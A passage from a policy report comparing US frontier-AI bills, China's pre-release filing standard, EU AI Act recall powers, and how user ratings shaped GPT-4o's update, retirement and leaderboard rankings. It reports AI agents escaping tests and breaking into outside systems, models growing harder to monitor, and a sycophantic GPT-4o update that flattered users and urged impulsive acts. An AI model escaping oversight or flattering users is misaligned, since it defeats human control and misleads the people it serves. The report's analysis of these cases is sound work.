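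The FRONTIER Act puts most of its duties on companies. Any developer of frontier models would have to publish a report on each new one. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, with revenue above $50 million, would also need a public safety framework and an annual audit. A developer with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would have to hire an independent evaluator to assess its practices continually, including its internal use of models. The bill would require a federal licence for evaluators but not for models.

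Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, as saying it focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and spares start-ups. Spending is also a longer-lasting way than computing power to identify those companies. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, but the companies that spend the most will probably still build many of the most capable models.

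A small company could still build a dangerous model cheaply, or fine-tune one that somebody else had trained. The bill partly addresses this by allowing emergency orders against any developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue. However, officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law before the secretary could stop it.

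### Free speech

The First Amendment makes it especially hard for the government to block speech in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. A developer could argue that an order against releasing a model resembles a ban on a book, because the model's answers are speech or because users have a right to receive them.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set conditions for state film licensing. The censor must carry the burden of proof, may hold a film back only briefly and must get a prompt decision from a court. If those conditions applied to AI models, Anthropic's draft would fit them best, because officials would have to persuade a judge before they could stop a model. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the secretary but could keep a developer out of court for 45 days. Claims that the law itself is unconstitutional are exempt from that wait, but the exemption may not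 help a developer who objects only to one order.

The government would answer that it is regulating a model's function, regardless of any speech the model produces. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court treated computer code as speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. This argument is convincing for an order that disables a model's hacking abilities, but less so for one that shuts down a whole chatbot, which people also use to write essays and argue about politics.

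### Slow approval

A regulator can err by approving something harmful or by holding back something useful. People harmed by a treatment can complain publicly, but a patient who would have benefited from a delayed one may never know. Officials therefore have an incentive to be too slow. Delaying an AI model also leaves defenders without a tool that could help them repair software.

Gottheimer replied that his bill "isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The 60-day limit supports his claim, because a developer would know the latest date for a decision. But the limit could also leave an understaffed NSA without enough time to review the most complicated models, which most need it. A developer would then have little reason to help the agency finish.

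Rep. Gottheimer does not think private testers could replace the NSA. He told an event in Washington in November that they lack the capacity and the security clearances. He had already complained in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that a purely voluntary scheme "lacks real teeth".

### Companies that write their own rules

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, Mother Jones reports. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that Anthropic is one of the companies its draft would regulate. Anthropic also has a particular interest in how a halt would work, because the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's best models in June with a letter. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would need to go through a judge.

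The provision serves the company's interests, but a judge with no stake in the dispute is still a sensible safeguard, especially when an administration has quarrelled with the company it wants to stop. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. Both proposals would let developers pay their evaluators. But under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would have to prove their independence to get a licence, and officials could revoke it. Press reports on Anthropic's draft mention only that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department.

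### State law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. According to Business Today, Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same areas.

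The Office of Rep. Obernolte argues that a single national standard would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". The duties would change little at first. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the safety frameworks required by a June forerunner of the bill closely tracked those in state laws. States would lose more later, when they wanted to respond to a new danger and had to wait for the federal government to act.

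States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. Florida's attempt to have a court stop OpenAI from training new models could probably continue if it rests on a general law. State attorneys general could also sue developers that broke the FRONTIER Act's transparency and auditing rules, but states could not set stricter rules.

The June version would have overridden state laws for only three years. A House Democratic commission on AI still did not support it, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The version introduced in July has no such time limit.

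Supporters of state power want federal law to set a floor that states may exceed, not a ceiling. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu would reject a ceiling and that in November Trahan outlined a new version of the FRONTIER Act with a floor. CNA reports that in June Anthropic said states should keep all their lawmaking power unless Congress passed a strong law. Anthropic's draft fits that position only if the draft itself counts as a strong law, and Mother Jones's criticism of the threshold suggests that many supporters of state power would disagree that it does.

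### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choices. The new Congress meets in January. Any bill that has not passed by then will expire and need a sponsor to reintroduce it.

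- **FRONTIER Act:** LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees in July. Trahan is now rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement.
- **AI Kill Switch Act:** The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants a vote before January and has since won the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, which could help him if he has to start again.
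- **American AI Security Act:** Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the bill a week after the elections, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Gottheimer has named national security and rogue AI agents among his subjects for the next Congress.
- **Anthropic's draft:** No member of Congress had publicly introduced it by the start of December. It may face competition in the Senate, where the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks.

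The Democratic majorities are too small to enact any of these proposals alone. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and President Trump, who has favoured self-regulation by the industry, could veto one that passed. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Trahan can drop Obernolte's name from her bill in January, but she will still need Republican votes to make it law.

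## China's registration before release and the EU's power to withdraw a model

China and the European Union have laws in force on when officials may stop an AI model, a question Congress has not yet decided for the US government. China checks an AI service before the public can use it. The EU lets a developer release a model without asking permission, but officials can have it withdrawn afterwards.

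### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise society, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) lists translation tools, coding assistants and customer-service bots among the products that may fall into this group.

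Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains its own model and wants to open a chatbot to the public. The company first checks the training data, the model's answers and its own safeguards against a national standard. It then applies through the local branch of the regulator, and the national office completes the filing and adds the chatbot to a public list. After launch, the company must show the model's name and filing number prominently in the chatbot or on its product page.

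A second company that connects a travel app to the Hangzhou model only has to register the app with the local regulator. The regulator normally does not review the model's training again, according to *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026). A dictionary, a provincial hospital and Beijing's citizen hotline have all used this simpler registration. A company that fine-tunes the model or runs its own copy needs the full filing.

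By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Four months earlier the totals were 988 and 598, so about a fifth of all filings came in those four months. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these figures do not equal the number of models or companies.

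The Measures do not cover research or tools that only a company's own staff use. A Chinese developer can therefore train a frontier model and run it internally without filing anything. These rules would not have covered a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### What the national standard tests

The tests come from standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image or undermining national unity, along with promoting terrorism or pornography. The other four are discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights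 such as privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

The provider builds its own bank of at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random for a check of the answers by people, and at least 1,000 for a check by software. In each check, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

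A separate test measures refusals, using at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The bank of questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a chatbot cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether and has to give answers that the authorities accept.

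Because the 90 per cent mark is an average, a model could pass with a serious weakness. If 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 are about inciting separatism, a random half of the bank will contain about 25 of them, and a model that failed them all would lose only 2.5 percentage points. An official who noticed would probably reject the chatbot, but its score alone would not disqualify it.

The standard also covers decisions a developer makes before training. The developer must sample each data source and reject it if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Rosenbacke and colleagues warned that an outside reviewer who sees only the finished model misses these earlier decisions. A Chinese reviewer can check some of them in the records the developer must keep.

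A model that runs on a phone is harder to supervise, because the provider cannot switch it off at a data centre. Seven of the services filed in July and August were of this kind, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The standard requires users to activate such a service through an official channel. The phone must also keep safety logs, receive updates when it connects to a network, and screen answers, for example against a list of keywords.

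As with Anthropic's draft bill in the United States, companies helped to write the rules they would have to follow. The standard's drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended, although according to its introduction it supports filing and registration. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published an English translation, finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given that Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

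The 31 risks concern the content of a model's answers, not abilities such as hacking or evading human control. A model could have those abilities and still pass every content test. Regulators have begun to consider such dangers separately. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes an August 2025 proposal that would require a further ethics review by experts for certain AI research, including work on highly autonomous decision systems.

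### The July 2026 rules on human-like AI

On 15 July 2026 China brought in separate rules for human-like AI services, such as virtual companions that imitate a personality and respond emotionally to the user. A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a member of staff take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide.

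Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents. A company can assess a character it designed much more easily than thousands its users invent, which may be why the companies disabled custom agents first. Users lost the agents because the companies expected trouble with regulators, so there was no official refusal for anyone to contest.

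Under the older rules, the Shanghai regulator summoned the company behind the companion app Zhumengdao in June 2025 because its virtual characters had produced vulgar content, Mondaq reports. Of the 133 services filed in September and October 2026, only one offered human-like interaction. The regulator did not publish the number of applicants, so it is unclear whether few companies applied or few passed.

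### How the EU identifies the riskiest models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates the developers of general-purpose models as well as the products that use them. Its strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act.

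The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of knowing that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the class, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission may consider factors such as how many people use the model. The FRONTIER Act would give officials no such power over smaller models.

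Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack, but does not need the Commission's approval before releasing it.

### From a question to a recall

The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. If it has doubts about a model, the act gives the Commission several powers.

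1. Under Article 91, it can request documents and other information. The request must explain its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for wrong or misleading answers.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the information falls short or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
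3. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer comply with the act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The two sides may negotiate first, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers binding.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Grounds include breaking the rules, refusing access to a model and ignoring a request under Article 93.

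In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply and a recall brings back products that customers already have. For a closed model, either would probably mean cutting off European users.

The act calls even a recall a "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined. The developer can read the penalty in advance, which OpenAI could not do when the White House asked it to delay GPT-5.6. A company with a very profitable model might still decide that paying the fine is cheaper than withdrawing the model, although it could be fined again if it kept refusing.

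Article 93 lets the Commission act where "necessary and appropriate", with no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The Commission could therefore restrict a released model that an evaluator expected to cause a $300 million cyberattack, which neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft would allow. But the open wording makes it harder for a developer to predict when the Commission will act.

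### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered how developers secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

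On 11 September, Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission was also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026).

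On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escapes. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but that her officials lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the officials had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

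Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. Four months after gaining its powers, it had publicly used only the power to request information.

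The Future Society and other groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement, including removing models from the market if necessary. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The Commission may be cautious because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

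### Does the act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence, because the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

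The wording of the exemption offers little support for that answer, because the exemption depends on whether the company has put the model on the market, not on where an agent ends up. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. This argument works best for a model already on sale in the EU, because its developer clearly has duties under the act. If the model had never left the company, the developer could reply that it had no such duties yet.

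A court may have to settle the question. If the Commission wins, its powers will cover some of developers' internal use of models, which outsiders rarely see. If it loses, a developer could test a dangerous model for months without coming under the act's strictest duties until it decided to sell the model.

### Political content, safety and rights

China and the EU both worry about discrimination and privacy, but their main concerns differ. The first risk on China's list is inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. In the EU, developers of the most advanced models must address the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

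Political screening also weakens people's ability to contest the system. If someone asks a chatbot for the best arguments against censorship, its developer has good reason to filter them out. The same filter may stop terrorist propaganda, but users can't easily tell which answers they have missed.

China and the EU both regulate models at more than one stage. Chinese providers have to monitor a service after launch and repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. A 2025 guide instructs them to report some serious incidents immediately, such as those affecting more than 10,000 users. In the EU, a developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends if it already knows that the model will pass the computing threshold.

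Of the two, only China normally makes developers register a model before the public can use it. This suits the risks in China's standard, because testers can find many offensive or defamatory answers by asking the model questions. The EU is more concerned with dangers that may appear only after people connect a model to other tools, and a test before release could miss these. The disadvantage of intervening after release is that the Commission may learn of such a danger from an attack.

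### Reasons and appeals

The Chinese regulator's notices cover the services that pass, but not which applicants were rejected or why. A rejected company can in principle ask for a review or sue, but if it needs the same regulator's approval for its next product, it has a strong reason to change the model and apply again instead.

A developer in the EU would have firmer rights. The Commission would have to state the exact grounds for a restriction and explain how to challenge it. Except in urgent cases, the developer would first have at least 10 working days to respond. It could then ask the EU's courts to cancel the decision or change a fine. Anthropic had none of these rights when Lutnick's letter arrived in June. But going to court does not automatically suspend a decision, so a developer could lose a year of European sales before winning its case.

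Users have fewer rights under the act. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. A company that builds its own product on a model can file a formal complaint against the developer, and an employee can report the developer anonymously, but a patient whose hospital uses that product can do neither. Under China's national standard, providers should accept complaints from the public, but a complaint goes first to the company that caused the problem.

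### What each has kept off the market

China's regulator does not publish its refusals, so outsiders cannot count them. The EU does not require approval before a general-purpose model is released, and by early December the Commission had not announced the withdrawal of any such model. The AI Act does ban some AI systems, and since 2 December these have included systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

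China has removed many products that were already in use. By June 2025, platforms working under the Shanghai regulator's guidance had taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline for breaking the rules, according to Mondaq. A national campaign that year also targeted models whose providers had never filed them. ByteDance and Alibaba disabled agents too, although in those cases the companies acted first.

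Other models are missing from the regulator's list because nobody submitted them, not because the regulator refused them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not offer ChatGPT or Claude in mainland China. Sabio warns that foreign companies may discover late in development that their model or its hosting cannot meet the filing requirements. The requirements can therefore keep out a product whose maker never applies, but it is hard to separate that effect from the American companies' own reasons for staying away.

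The best-known delays in the EU came from other laws. Google delayed its chatbot Bard there until July 2023, two months after launching it in about 180 countries, because the Irish data-protection regulator had raised concerns. Meta held back its AI assistant until March 2025 after the same regulator objected to its plan to train models on Europeans' posts. National bans on DeepSeek's app have also relied on data-protection law.

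Europeans had to wait for Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose who could use it. etailment reports that in September the Commission would not say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU. A full list of the versions Europeans are missing would therefore have to come from the developers.

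## GPT-4o: how users and their ratings shape which models survive

Users have no legal power to approve or withdraw a model, but developers closely track what they like. Users influence models by rating answers, using trial versions, voting on public leaderboards, and buying or cancelling subscriptions. All of these affected OpenAI's GPT-4o, which launched in May 2024. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original. In under a year, OpenAI withdrew an update that users had rated well, removed the whole model, brought it back, and then retired it.

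### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

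OpenAI trains such updates partly through reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A user who asks whether to send her boss an angry email may give a thumbs-up if the model says yes and a thumbs-down if it suggests waiting. If enough users rate answers this way, the model learns to agree with them.

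OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the signal from user ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings were therefore probably one of several causes.

The company had also tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much they used the model. The results were good. The update also did well on automated tests, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the trial users seemed to like it, and later described this as "the wrong call".

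The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the flattery because it relied on the same kind of feedback as the training. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and then do well in a test that counts ratings. OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, which shifts some control over launches from users to staff.

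### Removed in August 2025, then restored

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Wu reports that the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy in the launch demonstration. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) explains that GPT-5 came with a router that sent each question to either a faster model or a more thorough one. Users lost a familiar model and some of their control over which model replaced it.

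Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model* reported that Sam Altman admitted OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits, though he thought GPT-5 performed better in most ways. Within a week, OpenAI had returned the model to the menu for all paying customers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* adds that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again.

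*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. In about 27 per cent of the posts, users expressed an emotional attachment to the model, for example by treating it as a friend. In about 13 per cent, users described depending on it for work, and one of them called it a partner in a creative business. Lai also found that complaints about losing the choice of model went along with demands for users' rights, though the study could not show that one caused the other.

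Those posts came from only 381 accounts, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. It is unclear how many people cancelled their subscriptions, or how much the cancellations affected OpenAI's decision. The protesters clearly had influence, but no rule set how many of them it would take to bring a model back. Free users had no subscription to cancel, and they did not get GPT-4o back.

### Retired in February 2026

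On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had the features people had missed, including a warmer personality and more help with creative ideas. It also said that retiring old models let it focus on the ones most people used.

Altman had told users in August that usage would guide how long GPT-4o stayed, so the 0.1 per cent usage figure was a kind of vote. But OpenAI's own decisions also affected usage. GPT-4o was no longer the default, and only paying customers could select it. Since September, ChatGPT had also been able to switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had picked. OpenAI did not say whether the figure included free users, who could not select GPT-4o.

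In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used its service each week and acknowledged that "a single default can’t capture every preference". Even one in a thousand of those users would be 500,000 people.

OpenAI may have had another reason to retire GPT-4o. Wu notes that the company had presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". The January announcement did not mention this. If OpenAI thought GPT-4o was unhealthy for some users, the model's popularity should have mattered much less. Stating that reason would have allowed those users to examine and dispute it.

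The "plenty of notice" was 15 days. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside their own custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. When the company announced in May that it would retire two more models, it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Wu reports that programmers who built on GPT-4o lost the continually updated version on 17 February, and that the newest fixed version still available to them dated from November 2024.

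Wu collected 61,846 public posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a smaller OpenAI model to sort them by theme. Besides mourning a companion, many users argued about whether the replacement could do the same job and whether OpenAI had treated them reasonably. Posts under a protest hashtag can't show what most users thought, but they suggest that a newer model does not always replace the old one for the people who relied on it.

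### Votes on a public leaderboard

Users also influence models before they are released. On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. These votes determine the models' rankings. Developers advertise high rankings and can use the rankings to help decide which version of a model to release.

The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank chess and sports competitors. If AI model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, the probability that A wins is *eᵃ* / (*eᵃ* + *eᵇ*). The site estimates the strengths that best fit all the votes, so beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one.

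*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers could distort these scores by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result. Every score includes some luck, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the highest score, that score is probably a lucky one, and on average it will be higher than the score a single version would get.

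The researchers examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions leading up to its Llama 4 release. To measure how much luck affects scores, they secretly entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

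The team that runs LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise when it can choose among several scores. The team argues more convincingly that the effect is small, because the advantage of a lucky start fades as new votes arrive after a model's release. It calculates that testing 50 versions would add only about 11 points once a model had 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest a much larger gain, but their paper gives about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary.

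Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and the site relies on developers for models.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* shows that the current policy still lets developers test several unreleased versions and withdraw them. The score of a model tested this way stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. The new votes help correct for lucky scores, but a version that wins because voters enjoy its flattery will probably keep winning with new voters.

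Developers can also train a model to suit that taste. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's training from zero to 70 per cent, and its win rate on a test built to resemble the leaderboard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that an AI system, not people, had judged this test. It also defended the general practice in a post on X quoted by The Decoder, writing that if early testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

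### Do people prefer a model that flatters them?

Whether it is good for users' ratings to shape which models survive depends on what people prefer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often than people did, on average. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

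The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel like those on the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model set up to either endorse or criticise their behaviour.

| | Imagined quarrels (two experiments) | Real quarrels (live chat) |
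|---|---|---|
| **Belief that they were in the right** | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| **Willingness to apologise or make amends** | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

*Ratings after a flattering reply, compared with a critical one.*

Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require developers to test for sycophancy before release.

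The experiments compared a model that took the user's side with one that disapproved, but left out an important alternative, a tactful model that might have sympathised with the user while explaining the other person's view. Most people would rather hear they were right than wrong, but this doesn't mean they prefer flattery to good advice. The researchers also recorded people's stated intentions after one session. Someone who followed the advice and lost a friend might rate the model differently a month later.

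Still, the results fit what happened at OpenAI in April, when users in a short trial liked a version that the company withdrew within days of its launch. They also help explain a researcher's warning about #keep4o, cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. The model need not want to survive for this to happen. Ratings favour a warm and agreeable style, some users become attached to it, and those users then campaign to keep the model. This explanation fits only part of the protest, since other users wanted GPT-4o back for their work.

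### Is choosing a model a form of consent?

Agreement carries weight only under certain conditions, and a ChatGPT subscription meets them only in part. A patient's signature before an operation matters because she can refuse, the surgeon has explained the risks, and it is her own body. A defender of consumer choice can still argue that hundreds of millions of people have agreed to the models OpenAI gives them, because they picked ChatGPT freely and can leave whenever they like.

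Users can refuse by leaving, and some did in August, but they could not take GPT-4o with them because OpenAI held the weights and no competitor could offer the same model. Wu draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving an organisation) and voice (complaining to it). Exit is harder for someone who has spent months building work routines around one model. They may keep paying because starting again elsewhere would be worse, and the company will still count them as a satisfied customer. Large business buyers may reward developers that accept outside checks, but an individual can choose only from the models on offer.

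The risks are also hard to see. Users of the April update could tell it was pleasant, but not that a new reward signal had made it more likely to agree with them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". Telling them the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. A warning label might therefore do little to help users make an informed choice.

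Customers can accept an AI model's risks to themselves, but their payments don't show that other people affected by it accept those risks too. In one study, 75 per cent of participants apologised or admitted fault when writing to the other person in a quarrel after a chatbot had criticised their behaviour, compared with 50 per cent after it had flattered them. The other person had not chosen the chatbot and could not cancel it. The same is true of someone whose hospital is attacked with the help of an AI model.

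The strongest reply is that markets reveal needs that experts miss. In August OpenAI believed that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o in most ways, but users showed the company what it had overlooked, and it changed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response. A regulator that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on standard tests would probably have made the same mistake. Customers also don't have to justify their choices to a committee. A novelist who works better with an older model can keep using it as long as the company sells it.

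In April, though, a few expert testers had noticed something that users' ratings did not show. A thumbs-up records how an answer feels within seconds of reading it, whereas many of the August complaints came from people who had worked with GPT-4o for months and could say what they had lost. Developers could learn more by asking users weeks later whether the advice had helped, and by giving those answers more weight than quick ratings.

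Developers may be able to protect users and still give them the warmth they liked in GPT-4o. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the AI's replies separately from their content. A friendly tone made no significant difference to whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. The harm came from uncritical agreement, which developers could remove without changing the tone.

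### What happens to a retired model

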